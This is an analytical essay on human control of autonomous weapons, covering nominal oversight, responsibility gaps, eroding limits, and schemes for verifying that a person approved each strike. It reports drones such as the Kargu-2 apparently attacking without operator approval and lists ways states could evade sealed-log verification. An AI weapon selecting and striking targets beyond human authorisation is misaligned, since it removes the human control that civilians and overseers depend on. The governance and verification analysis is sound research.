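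The article proposes several procedures for such moments. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item. A second person would have to authorise riskier strikes. The legal officer would work through five set questions, including what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. If the legal officer had only 30 seconds, that would leave six seconds for each question and its answer.

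These are sensible habits, but a commander could acknowledge all four items and still have no idea whether the target was right. The article itself warns that an institution which asks only whether the operator followed the procedure "will get the procedural process right and the cognitive question wrong".

Sahoo writes that the Control Quality Score replaces the "unanswerable question" of whether a system has meaningful human control with an answerable one about how good that control is at a given moment. A substitute measure can be reasonable when evidence links it to the outcome. Doctors can use blood pressure to estimate the risk of a stroke because long studies have shown how the two are related. Nobody has yet shown that drones with a score of 0.9 attack fewer wrong targets than drones with a score of 0.6.

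A better design could deal with much of this problem. Bode (2026), a political scientist and co-author of the study of air defences discussed earlier, told a UN meeting in Geneva that control is nominal when people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. Designers can check whether people have each of these. Bode recommends that operators be able to compare a system's output with other sources and challenge it. Operators also need a way to report faults to the people who built the system, so that someone fixes them.

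*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) collects similar advice from surveys and interviews with military, legal and technical experts. It warns against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval". It defines human agency as understanding what the system will do, being able to decide in time, and being able to affect how the system is used. An operator who understands the weapon but has no working abort button lacks the third.

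Green would require an agency to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval, before adopting an algorithm. For the Australian proposal, this might mean testing whether commanders whose legal officers ask the five questions reject more bad recommendations than commanders without the script. If they do, the script is not only procedural. But no script will help a crew that has ten seconds to decide.

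### When the buyer grades the weapon

Even a good test is a weak safeguard if the organisation that wants the weapon sets the pass mark. In Sahoo's framework, the procurement agency runs the test of how well an agent interprets orders and decides what score is good enough. The commander sets the irreversibility budget, can add to it, and is responsible for starting the review that a low score requires. National regulators audit the tests and conduct or oversee the reviews, which helps if they are independent of the defence ministry. In the United States, the officials who approve autonomous weapons all work for the department that will use them.

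The choice of numbers leaves plenty of room for discretion. Nayak and colleagues call the weights in their score "illustrative", and they found no published study in which people were asked to weigh the same five qualities. Even an official acting in good faith, under pressure to deliver drones this year, may think that a pass mark of 0.75 is as defensible as 0.8, because no evidence favours either.

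Defenders can reply that armed forces have strong reasons to test honestly, since a bad weapon loses battles and kills their own troops. This is a good argument about reliability in general, but it is weaker for mistakes that mostly harm civilians on the other side, because the armed forces suffer little from them.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes an outside check on autonomous cyber weapons used offensively. The government would have to notify a security-cleared legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising a deployment. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was responsible and had assessed proportionality, and it would describe the targets and the foreseeable collateral effects. The committee would then publish a redacted summary.

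A government could satisfy this requirement with a well-written but empty form, which Malik and colleagues call "hollow compliance". They would therefore let the committee question the reviewers in closed session. A false claim that someone weighed the expected harm to civilians is easy to write down, but much harder for several people to keep up when legislators ask what they considered, how long it took and who disagreed. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight, but it seems plausible.

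Malik and colleagues examined six oversight bodies, in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. At most one of them could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often also deny them information about particular ongoing operations.

The scheme would also need changes for physical weapons. A notice that arrives after three days cannot stop a munition that searches for two hours, and no committee could examine every launch of a cheap drone. It would make more sense to notify legislators about each type of weapon and each campaign, and to let them question the people who set the thresholds. An architecture is therefore open to the charge of self-certification unless somebody outside the ministry can see the evidence and has the power to act on it, and engineers cannot supply that oversight.

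### When many people each hold a small part

Suppose the radar munition destroys a civilian weather radar and kills a technician because, as in the earlier case of the airport control tower, several people relied on each other's reasonable assumptions. Even though the technician died, each of them can give a fairly good account of their own part.

Business ethicists call this the problem of "many hands". Autonomy adds a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the "responsibility gap" in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that manufacturers may be unable to foresee what a learning machine will do, which makes it hard to hold them responsible. Society then has to ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of its actions. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

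Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Giulio Mecacci later divided the problem into four gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises:

- a culpability gap, when nobody can fairly take the blame for the harm;
- a moral accountability gap, when those involved cannot explain why the decision came about;
- a public accountability gap, when citizens get no explanation from officials;
- an active responsibility gap, when nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

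Good records and a duty to publish findings can narrow the two accountability gaps. The active responsibility gap matters most for the procedural objection because it concerns what people could have done before the strike. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* argues that a nominal supervisor does not close any of the four gaps. It adds, citing Green, that requiring a human in the loop may shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff.

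One reply is that the person who starts the weapon is responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has a choice and can foresee that the weapon may make errors, so the commander can be morally to blame if it kills the wrong person. This is convincing when the risk was high or the commander was careless, but less so when the commander took every reasonable precaution and the weapon failed in a way nobody had seen before.

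Criminal law may require more than moral blame does. Malik and colleagues cite the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, in which appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled that a commander could not be held liable for negligence. The commander had to have information that put him on notice of offences, and "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The International Criminal Court's statute is broader and covers military commanders who "should have known". But both rules concern crimes by subordinates, so lawyers would still have to settle how they apply to a machine.

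The responsibility of states is clearer. Under the general rules on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, whether a soldier or a machine picked the target. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which the state would answer for harm caused by autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. The technician's family might then receive compensation, although nobody would go to prison.

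Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove a formal limit on dividing up responsibility. They set four conditions for a fair scheme:

- People and machines answer only for outcomes to which they contributed.
- None of them answers for more than it could foresee.
- At least one of them bears a substantial share.
- The shares add up to the whole.

No scheme can meet all four once the machines are autonomous enough and people and machines influence each other in a loop. For a loop of three, the autonomy threshold is two-thirds. Roughly, if each member could foresee less than a third of the outcome, the largest shares of responsibility they may fairly bear add up to less than the whole. Extra oversight or audits help only if they also make the machines less autonomous.

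The theorem does not cover every autonomous weapon. The radar munition forms no such loop after launch, because it and its commander can no longer affect each other. A legal system can also give up one of the conditions. Courts in civil cases sometimes hold each of several defendants liable for the entire harm, whatever their individual share, and Tibebu and Shemtaga see this as a precedent for shared accountability.

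A better design can therefore do much to reduce the diffusion of responsibility. It can name one officer who answers for the whole mission, give that officer the information and power to stop it, and make the state pay for wrongful harm. An officer without the power to stop the mission would be a scapegoat. No design can make somebody culpable for an accident that nobody could have foreseen, but the same is true of accidents with ordinary military equipment, such as a burst tyre on an army lorry.

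### When limits loosen

Even an architecture that works when it enters service may later stop working. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, distinguishes legal norms, which states write down, from social norms, which are shared and often unspoken ideas of what is appropriate. She argues that armed forces, simply by building and using weapons, have for decades been creating a social norm that accepts a reduced human role in controlling them as good enough.

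Air defences are the oldest example. Their operators have gone from controlling to supervising, and by one estimate 89 states now have these systems. Loitering munitions continue the trend, and at least 15 armed forces use them. The anti-personnel models Bode examined could stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so the last human decision can come hours before the strike.

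Many of these munitions also seem able to attack without approval, though this ability goes unused. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used one model, the Turkish Kargu-2, autonomously in 2020. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs its missions, but it had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Bode thinks that armed forces with such a capability may eventually use it. A unit under fire has an obvious reason to let a drone finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the link to its operator.

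Bode does not claim that anyone planned this. The University of Southern Denmark (2021), summarising Bode's earlier work with Watts, warned that a norm that nobody scrutinises would undermine efforts to write meaningful human control into law.

Practice sometimes tightens during a war, though. British rules in Afghanistan led the Royal Air Force to buy a version of the Brimstone missile that lets a person mark the exact vehicle. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force made crews ask permission before every launch. Both changes came when the attackers controlled the air and could tolerate delay, which may not be true in a war between equals.

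Better design can make erosion slower and easier to see. An architecture can require a formal decision before a limit is relaxed, an expiry date for the relaxation and notice to somebody outside the unit. Bode recommends that states spell out what each person is there to do, such as catching errors, acting as a fail-safe, slowing decisions down or preserving accountability. A state that removed a person would then have to say which of these jobs it was giving up.

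Records can also speed up erosion. If a log shows that operators approved 10,000 recommendations in a row, officers may conclude that the approval step is useless as a safeguard, or that the software no longer needs it. A government can still change the limits it sets for itself, and the CCW conference in November did not alter this.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill a person

These problems all depend on facts or institutions, so evidence and reform could in theory reduce them. The objection of principle does not depend on either. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that must not be crossed". Even with careful testing, tight limits and an alert commander, a machine still applies a profile to a human being and kills whoever matches.

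This view is usually based on the dignity argument. Killing someone is so serious that the decision should be made by somebody who understands what a life is and could choose to spare it. A machine does not understand life or death, so a person it selects dies as an object that met certain criteria, even if the attack is lawful and a soldier would also have fired.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre that illustrates the argument. In Afghanistan, a little girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. She may have been a lawful target, but the soldiers did not target her. A weapon programmed to attack lawful targets might have killed her. Engineers could add a rule about children, but the dignity argument would still apply to anyone else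 they had not thought to exempt.

The dignity argument has serious replies. Soldiers have long killed people they never saw, with artillery and bombs, and few people think every such death violates dignity in a way that a rifle shot does not. Wood would add that the commander makes the decision and the machine only carries it out. And if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, the civilians who lived as a result might reasonably care more about surviving than about who or what selected the targets.

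The comparison with artillery is the hardest for defenders of the dignity argument to answer. They can say that a gunner at least chooses where the shell lands, while an autonomous weapon picks out a particular person. But it is not obvious why being picked out by software is worse than being hit because one happened to stand in the wrong place. People who share the intuition that it is worse tend to find it very strong, and it is hard to see what evidence could persuade those who don't.

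No governance architecture can meet this objection for an autonomous weapon that targets people. Requiring a person to choose each human target would meet it, but the weapon would no longer be autonomous. As Guterres states it, however, the objection concerns only the targeting of humans, so it would not obviously forbid Phalanx from shooting at a missile. The case of the radar munition is less clear, because it targets a signal but may kill the crew beside the transmitter. Someone could therefore accept a good architecture for weapons that attack objects and still want a ban on those that attack people, which is roughly what the ICRC recommends.

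### The case for procedure

Defenders of governance architectures can accept many of these criticisms and still argue that procedure is the best available protection. Law relies on procedure wherever intentions are hard to observe. A court that cannot see whether a commander cared about the civilians near a target can still establish whether the commander asked for a damage estimate and waited for the answer. Rules of engagement similarly specify when to fire, because an instruction to act with due regard for human life would be hard for a frightened soldier to apply at night and impossible to check afterwards.

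In humanitarian law, procedure is part of the substance. The duty to take precautions requires people to do certain things, such as verifying the target, and a checklist that makes them do these things helps to fulfil the duty as well as document it. The Australian article makes the practical argument that without a set procedure, each commander will invent one on the spot, and some will invent a bad one.

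Defenders also object to comparing autonomous weapons with a perfect soldier. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) notes that most modern weapons already have a gap in time and space between a decision and its effect. Devitt gives the example of a child who walks into a building after someone has fired at it. People have usually regarded such deaths as terrible but not immoral, because the attacker did the best they could with what they knew. If an autonomous weapon could detect the child and turn away, it would be odd to forbid the weapon because no human was steering it.

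This argument is strong against anyone who claims that human operation is always safer. It is less effective against the procedural objection, which is about control as well as accuracy. It also holds only for weapons that can recognise a child in those conditions, which a radar-homing seeker cannot do. Software mistakes can also repeat. If one gunner misreads a signal, the next may not, but a thousand munitions with the same library will probably all misread it.

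The last argument is that a rule protects people only if someone can put it into practice. Sahoo complains that years of diplomacy have established the principle of human control but not who should do what when that control fails. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes policymakers who favour modest steps, including non-binding guidance, because such steps can still influence behaviour and prepare the way for law. In the present political climate, "something might be better than nothing".

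Whether a procedure is better than none depends on what would happen without it. If an army is going to field the weapon anyway, even a mediocre procedure will probably prevent some deaths. But if a hesitant government approves the weapon only because the procedure exists, Green's warning about a false sense of security applies, and the procedure could lead to deaths. Both situations seem likely, so defenders and critics may each be right about different governments.

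### How far the aviation comparison goes

Aviation is the defenders' best example of procedure that works. Nobody can see whether a pilot is paying attention, so airlines rely on checklists, standard phrases, licences and simulator training. A pilot can read out a checklist without thinking, just as an operator can press "confirm" without reading, yet flying is very safe.

But checklists are only part of the reason. After a serious airline accident, investigators independent of the airline examine the wreckage and recordings, and they normally publish their findings. Other countries involved can take part. If crews have been completing a step without noticing what it was supposed to reveal, somebody eventually finds out and changes it. The industry can also learn from tens of millions of flights a year.

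The Boeing 737 MAX shows the value of this outside check. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, so aviation also had a self-certification problem. The procedure failed badly, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Within months, regulators around the world had grounded the aircraft and public investigations had exposed faults in both the design and the approval.

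Armed forces have parts of such a system. The British inquiry into the Tornado and the Navy's investigation of the *Gettysburg* are both public and quite critical. Bode said in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that shootdowns of friendly aircraft often led to greater openness about how air defences operated. But in those cases the armed forces investigated themselves and chose what to release. When Iran shot down Flight 752, it also led the official accident investigation, and Canada and Ukraine rejected the report as inadequate.

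Mistakes that bring down aircraft are also easy to detect. Bode's analysis of air defences draws on five cases, three involving airliners and two involving friendly-fire shootdowns. Airliners have passenger lists, and an air force notices when a jet does not come back. If a munition kills a farmer in enemy-held territory, the attacker may record a successful strike and not investigate. An architecture could therefore appear to work well for years because nobody had counted its mistakes.

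Aviation also rarely faces an enemy who studies its checklists. An opponent in war will learn which sensor a crew trusts most and try to fake a target, jam a link or lower a control score. Publishing every failure, which makes aviation safer, could show that opponent where to attack. Some secrecy is therefore reasonable, but it removes much of the outside scrutiny that makes aviation's procedures credible.

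The comparison works best for training, tests and accidents that harm an armed force's own side, where the facts are available and the incentive to learn is strong. It is weakest for harm to civilians in enemy territory. Sahoo proposes "aviation-style" incident reporting between states, but mainly to keep them from mistaking a loss of control for deliberate escalation. Sahoo would also tell civilian overseers that an incident had happened, who was accountable and what had changed, while keeping the technical details classified. This is a workable compromise on secrecy. To catch the mistakes that a control score misses, investigators would also need to open a case after any credible report of civilian deaths, even if the score had stayed high throughout the mission.

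## Whether outsiders can verify compliance

Anyone investigating such a death would want to know whether a person approved the attack. The wreckage may not reveal this, because many drones can attack with or without an operator's approval. Rival governments have the same difficulty. If they cannot check another state's promise of human control, they have a reason to build weapons in case the promise is false.

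### A setting that leaves no trace

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. Nobody has a comparable instrument for telling whether a drone's software needs a human command before the drone attacks.

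Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers software inspection unworkable as a way to verify compliance. Armed forces would find it far too intrusive, and a clean result would mean little because the owner could load a different version afterwards. For example, technicians could remove the approval requirement from all 500 drones at a base the day after inspectors confirmed it was there.

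A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, since inspectors can see bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. But around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. An American commission on AI and national security concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended research to change that. Altmann, a German physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, says governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for rejecting treaties they disliked.

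*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) suggests checking whether a person controlled each attack a weapon made. Outsiders might be able to show this, though they may never be able to show that the weapon cannot attack by itself.

### Sealing the record of an attack

The method comes from *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a paper by Gubrud and Altmann for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose members include scientists who want a ban on autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann imagine a treaty under which a person must select every target and start every attack, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming projectiles. An international organisation would check compliance.

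The scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. With the details that Altmann added in 2024, the steps are as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
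2. When the operator orders the attack, a device at the station stores a hash of this record and the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are public.
3. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the drone, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. The drone's glass box notes when the weapon fired and stores a hash of the drone's own data.
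5. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes and check that the boxes work. The full records stay with the state.
6. If someone disputes the attack, the organisation asks for the full records, calculates their hashes and compares them with those it already holds.

Suppose a drone kills a farmer in May and the state says that an operator approved the strike. The organisation holds a hash from the control station stamped 14:03:05, and the drone's box recorded the shot at 14:03:09. If the box had recorded the shot at 14:03:02, the operator's command could not have caused it. In November the state hands over its video and the hash matches, so the organisation knows that nobody edited the video over the summer.

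Verification depends heavily on who holds the hashes. *Hearsay* (2026), which assesses the logs of software that runs AI agents, does not accept a log as tamper-evident if only the system that wrote it has signed it. An outsider needs to compare the log with something the system did not write. In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the hashes meet this test once inspectors have collected them. Until then, verification relies on the state being unable to tamper with the boxes. This period could last six months if inspectors come twice a year. Altmann suggests that states could also send the hashes through a secure channel, which would shorten it.

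### What a matching hash proves

A match proves that the record existed when the box stored its hash and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the record was complete or truthful in the first place. How well the scheme works therefore depends on how a state cheats:

| What the state does | Would the scheme expose it? |
|---|---|
| Edits the video months later | Yes, because the hash no longer matches |
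| Destroys the record of an embarrassing attack | Yes, if inspectors already hold its hash |
| Lets the drone fire first and adds an approval afterwards | Yes, if the clocks and boxes are sound |
| Feeds a staged video into the control station | Not by itself, because the false video gets a valid hash |
| Uses a drone that it never registered | No, unless other evidence connects the drone to the attack |
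| Has an operator approve everything without looking | Only if the timing gives it away |

The last case raises the procedural objection again. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire if they do not. A log can show that this requirement was not met. If an operator approved a strike half a second after the target appeared, an investigator could reasonably conclude that nobody had assessed the target. But if the operator took 40 seconds, the log cannot show whether they were studying the image or thinking about something else.

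A complete log of the Tornado shootdown would have contained a valid command to fire. It would also have shown how little of the air picture the operators could see, which is a good reason to record their screens as well as the command.

The scheme does not accommodate the radar munition, since nobody selects its target. If a treaty did allow such weapons, a sealed record could show the area, time limit and signal library the commander had set, but not what the munition did after launch. Altmann suggests that a weapon that destroys itself in an attack should first send its data to the control station, but the radar munition has no link through which to do this.

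Altmann thinks the equipment would cost little, because armed forces already record their remote-control attacks. He accepts that researchers still need to build and test the system, and to study systematically how states might cheat. He sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle.

### Evidence from wreckage and from chips

More recent proposals try to rely less on a state's cooperation. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, recommends examining crashed or shot-down drones, of which the war in Ukraine has produced many. Investigators can recover flight logs and images, and trace components. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly attacked by itself. Behaviour can also suggest autonomy, for example when a drone reacts too fast for a person to be controlling it, or when hundreds of drones adapt to events together and no army could supply that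 many operators.

These clues can mislead. Drones may follow preprogrammed routes, and military models may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn also treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone cannot attack autonomously. This seems to overstate the evidence, because the original Brimstone missile could find armoured vehicles by itself long before such chips were common. Wreckage is much better evidence of what a weapon could do than of which setting its owner used.

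*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could fit drones with secure processors that confirm to a rival that the drones require a human in the loop, though it calls the idea speculative. A state could stop the verification at any time, although it might hesitate if its rival could do the same. The owner might also replace the chip when war broke out, which would make the peacetime guarantee worth little to an enemy. The companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), calls preventing such replacement "a very difficult problem".

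Tamper-evident logs are closer to ordinary engineering. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends them for drones in general and notes that international rules already require makers of vehicle software to keep traceable records. It expects similar requirements elsewhere only after an accident prompts them. The Geneva talks lend this prediction some support. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep a provision that autonomous weapons be traceable, but the final report omits the word.

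### Watchdogs inside the government

No international inspectorate for autonomous weapons exists, so for now the best-placed checkers work for the state that owns the weapons. Their findings often stay secret. For example, according to Malik and colleagues, no state has publicly disclosed a weapons review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Outsiders therefore have to ask whether the checkers are independent and have enough staff and access. In the United States, several of these checks have weakened since 2025.

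Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office more than 40 years ago. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), Congress did so because the armed services were not testing weapons adequately and legislators were not getting the information they needed. The testing office's director decides on much of the retesting when a weapon's software changes.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported. He wrote in a memo, quoted by Military Times (2025), that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s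 Independent Test Office* (2025). The Pentagon also ended all work for the office by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded think tank, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The office had 173 weapons programmes on its list in 2025, nearly four per remaining staff member, up from fewer than two. Staff said they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Ending a support contract had also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

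The Pentagon made deeper cuts to the staff who study civilian harm. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The report puts the reduction at about two-thirds, but its own figures work out to more than three-quarters. The Pentagon also ended a project to build a standard database of civilian harm. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the wider programme had gone, and that Central Command's team of ten had fallen to one before a handful of posts returned for the war with Iran.

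The official explanation is a "realignment of priorities and resources". Defence officials told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the cuts were part of a shift towards "lethality". According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), American forces have killed hundreds of non-combatants since then, and the cuts may be partly reversed in response. The number of American strikes also rose sharply, so the deaths alone do not establish what effect the cuts had. That effect is harder to determine without the database and most of the investigators.

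In an exercise, the remaining staff tested an AI assistant that cut the time needed to check information about civilians by 97%. The assistant may well help planners before a strike, but it does not replace an investigator afterwards.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined the civilian-harm programme, but officials refused to let its inspectors observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress. Components reported their own progress in the tool, and an official admitted that the data was incomplete and inaccurate. The inspectors also warned that the department might not be complying with its legally required policy on civilian casualties. The under secretary for policy replied that the department was complying with the law on the centre because the centre still had full-time staff. The inspectors answered that the law also gives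 the centre specific tasks, and left their recommendation open.

In this dispute, the internal inspectors could publish a critical report, which is more than most armed forces allow, but they could not make the department act on it. Their sources may also become more cautious. Hegseth, who said the inspector general's office had been "weaponized", issued a memo ordering it to identify people who make complaints instead of letting them stay anonymous, according to the Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*.

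Losing informants would make human control much harder to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that whistleblowers and staff interviews can check loosely defined commitments that technical methods cannot. A log might show that an operator pressed a button, but a colleague could say that the unit had orders to approve everything. The paper also recommends anonymous channels for countries to share reports of AI incidents.

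Legislators can ask such questions too, if officials are allowed to answer. CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress* reports that nearly all contact between the Pentagon and Congress now requires formal approval, though the inspector general is exempt. A department can have good reasons to want its officials to give consistent answers, but the rule also lets its leaders decide which tester or commander a committee hears from.

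### How much to disclose, and when

Armed forces have good reasons to keep much of this evidence secret. Drone video can reveal how good the drone's sensors are, and an enemy who learned which signals the radar munition ignores could copy them. These reasons weaken with time, and they hardly apply to some facts, such as how many attacks an operator approved and how many they refused.

Sealed records make delay more acceptable, because the state cannot use the waiting time to rewrite its account. They do not help a family that wants an answer before the war ends. A state can also refuse to open a record when the time comes. Refusal does not prove a violation, but if a state promises to open its records and then refuses only the disputed ones, others might suspect one.

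The choice of records matters as much as the timing, since a state that picks its own examples will pick favorable ones. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) describes a solution for nuclear missiles that requires no agreement from rivals. A state that has promised to keep some silos empty commits to an encrypted list, a public random number selects a silo, and satellite images show whether it is empty.

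A state could do something similar with attacks by publishing the hashes of all its attack records and letting a random number decide which ones inspectors see. If 2% of a large number of records showed no valid human command, and inspectors opened 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

With 20 records, the chance would be only about a third. The calculation covers only listed attacks, so inspectors would still need satellites, witnesses or wreckage to find any attacks the state left out.

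### Inspected and uninspected treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention are a natural comparison because both ban a whole class of weapons, but only the first has formal verification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the chemical weapons inspectorate visits declared sites, takes samples and compares declarations with trade and factory records. Members can also demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of a place they suspect.

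*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states have "notoriously violated" the biological weapons treaty. The worst known case was the Soviet Union, which ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Its rivals had no right to inspect the laboratories and had to rely on intelligence and defectors. For chemical weapons, inspectors can check the stocks that states declare.

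Yet nobody has ever used a challenge inspection. The threat may deter cheating, or governments may be reluctant to make a public accusation that could prove wrong. Either way, a right to inspect reassures others only if they believe somebody would use it. Altmann's scheme would face the same problem if it relied on challenges alone, which is another argument for random checks.

Autonomous weapons look more like biological weapons. A laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon with much of the same equipment, and the same drone can attack with or without waiting for human approval. But a nuclear promise can earn some trust even without inspections. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia each pledged to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships, with no arrangement for checking. Patton and Podvig write that outsiders can be certain the United States did so, because its military planning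 and purchasing are so open. They think Russia probably did too, but are much less confident.

Domestic watchdogs also affect how much foreign governments can trust a state's promises. A rival can learn things from a frank American test report or a critical inspector general's report that it could not learn from an official assurance. Cutting the offices that write these reports may speed up weapons programmes, but it also removes some of the evidence that would make an American promise of human control more believable than a Russian one.

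### Rules without full verification

States regularly respect some rules that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann's examples are the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. The landmine and cluster munition treaties have no permanent inspectorate either, but non-governmental organisations publish a respected monitor of who complies. Such a rule gives lawyers and officers inside a government something to cite when they object to a weapon, and it makes a violation embarrassing when it becomes public.

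GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, disagrees about autonomous weapons. It considers voluntary measures clearly insufficient and warns that these weapons will spread without treaty obligations and verification. Altmann's reasoning supports this view. If one side secretly keeps a weapon that could decide a battle, an honest rival may lose, so even honest states have a motive to cheat. Armies give up little by forgoing dumdum bullets, but they might give up a lot if every one of their drones had to wait for an operator and the enemy's did not.

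The seriousness of this problem depends on the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann expect that the most powerful autonomous systems, such as large swarms, would need extensive testing that a state could hardly hide. Verification is harder for small drones, since hobbyists have already built paintball guns that find and shoot targets by themselves. An undetected violation with a few drones would be terrible for the people they hit but would probably not change the military balance, so a treaty could survive it.

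Some rules are much easier to check than others. If states use the 2027 and 2028 talks to require human approval for every strike, outsiders will need sealed logs or something equally intrusive to enforce the rule. Checking a ban on sending autonomous weapons to search for targets in towns would depend less on evidence from the software. Residents could report where a drone circled and what it hit, and the state would then have to show that a person had chosen the target.

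## Tests that could decide the dispute

An experiment can show what a weapon would do if its operator were asleep, because testers know which targets are wrong and can run the same situation again without the operator. Residents can report what a drone hit, and a sealed log can show that somebody approved the strike, but neither shows what the weapon would have done without the operator.

Supporters of governance architectures and their critics should expect different results:

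| What testers do | If people really control the weapon | If control is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the same missions with every approval given automatically | More wrong attacks | About as many wrong attacks |
| Plant wrong recommendations | Operators refuse most of them, and few of the right ones | Refusals have little to do with whether the target is wrong |
| Add jamming, deception and time pressure | The weapon attacks less when operators cannot judge | Approvals continue at much the same rate |
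| Make a limit expensive to respect | The limit holds, or someone with authority openly changes it | Crews or commanders find ways around it |

The signatures and logs could look the same in both columns.

The replay works for a weapon whose operator approves each attack. For the radar-hunting munition, which nobody can contact after launch, testers would have to study the commander instead. They could give 30 commanders the same briefing, let each one set the area, time and targets, and compare the simulated results with those of standard limits. They could also plant an error in the briefing, such as saying that the signal library contains only military radars when it also includes the airport's. Commanders who check the library and move the search area are exercising the kind of control Wood has in mind. If all 30 sign the order without noticing the error, their signatures don't amount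 to control, even on Wood's view.

### How much of the outcome comes from the human

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to put a number on the human contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an event has several possible outcomes with probabilities *p*, its entropy in bits is

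$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let *Y* be the machine's label for an object, "target" or "not a target", and let *Z* be what happens to the object, attack or no attack. The human share is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once *Y* is known, divided by the total uncertainty about *Z*:

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

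The value is 0 if the label always determines what happens, in which case the human adds nothing, and 1 if the label has no bearing on what happens.

Suppose a machine labels 1,000 objects, half of them as targets, and the operator can overrule it either way. An operator who always follows the machine scores 0. Another operator overrules 10% of the labels of each kind. The weapon still attacks half the objects, so *H(Z)* is 1 bit. For any given label, there is a 90% chance that the operator follows it, so

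$$H(Z \mid Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

and the human share is 0.47.

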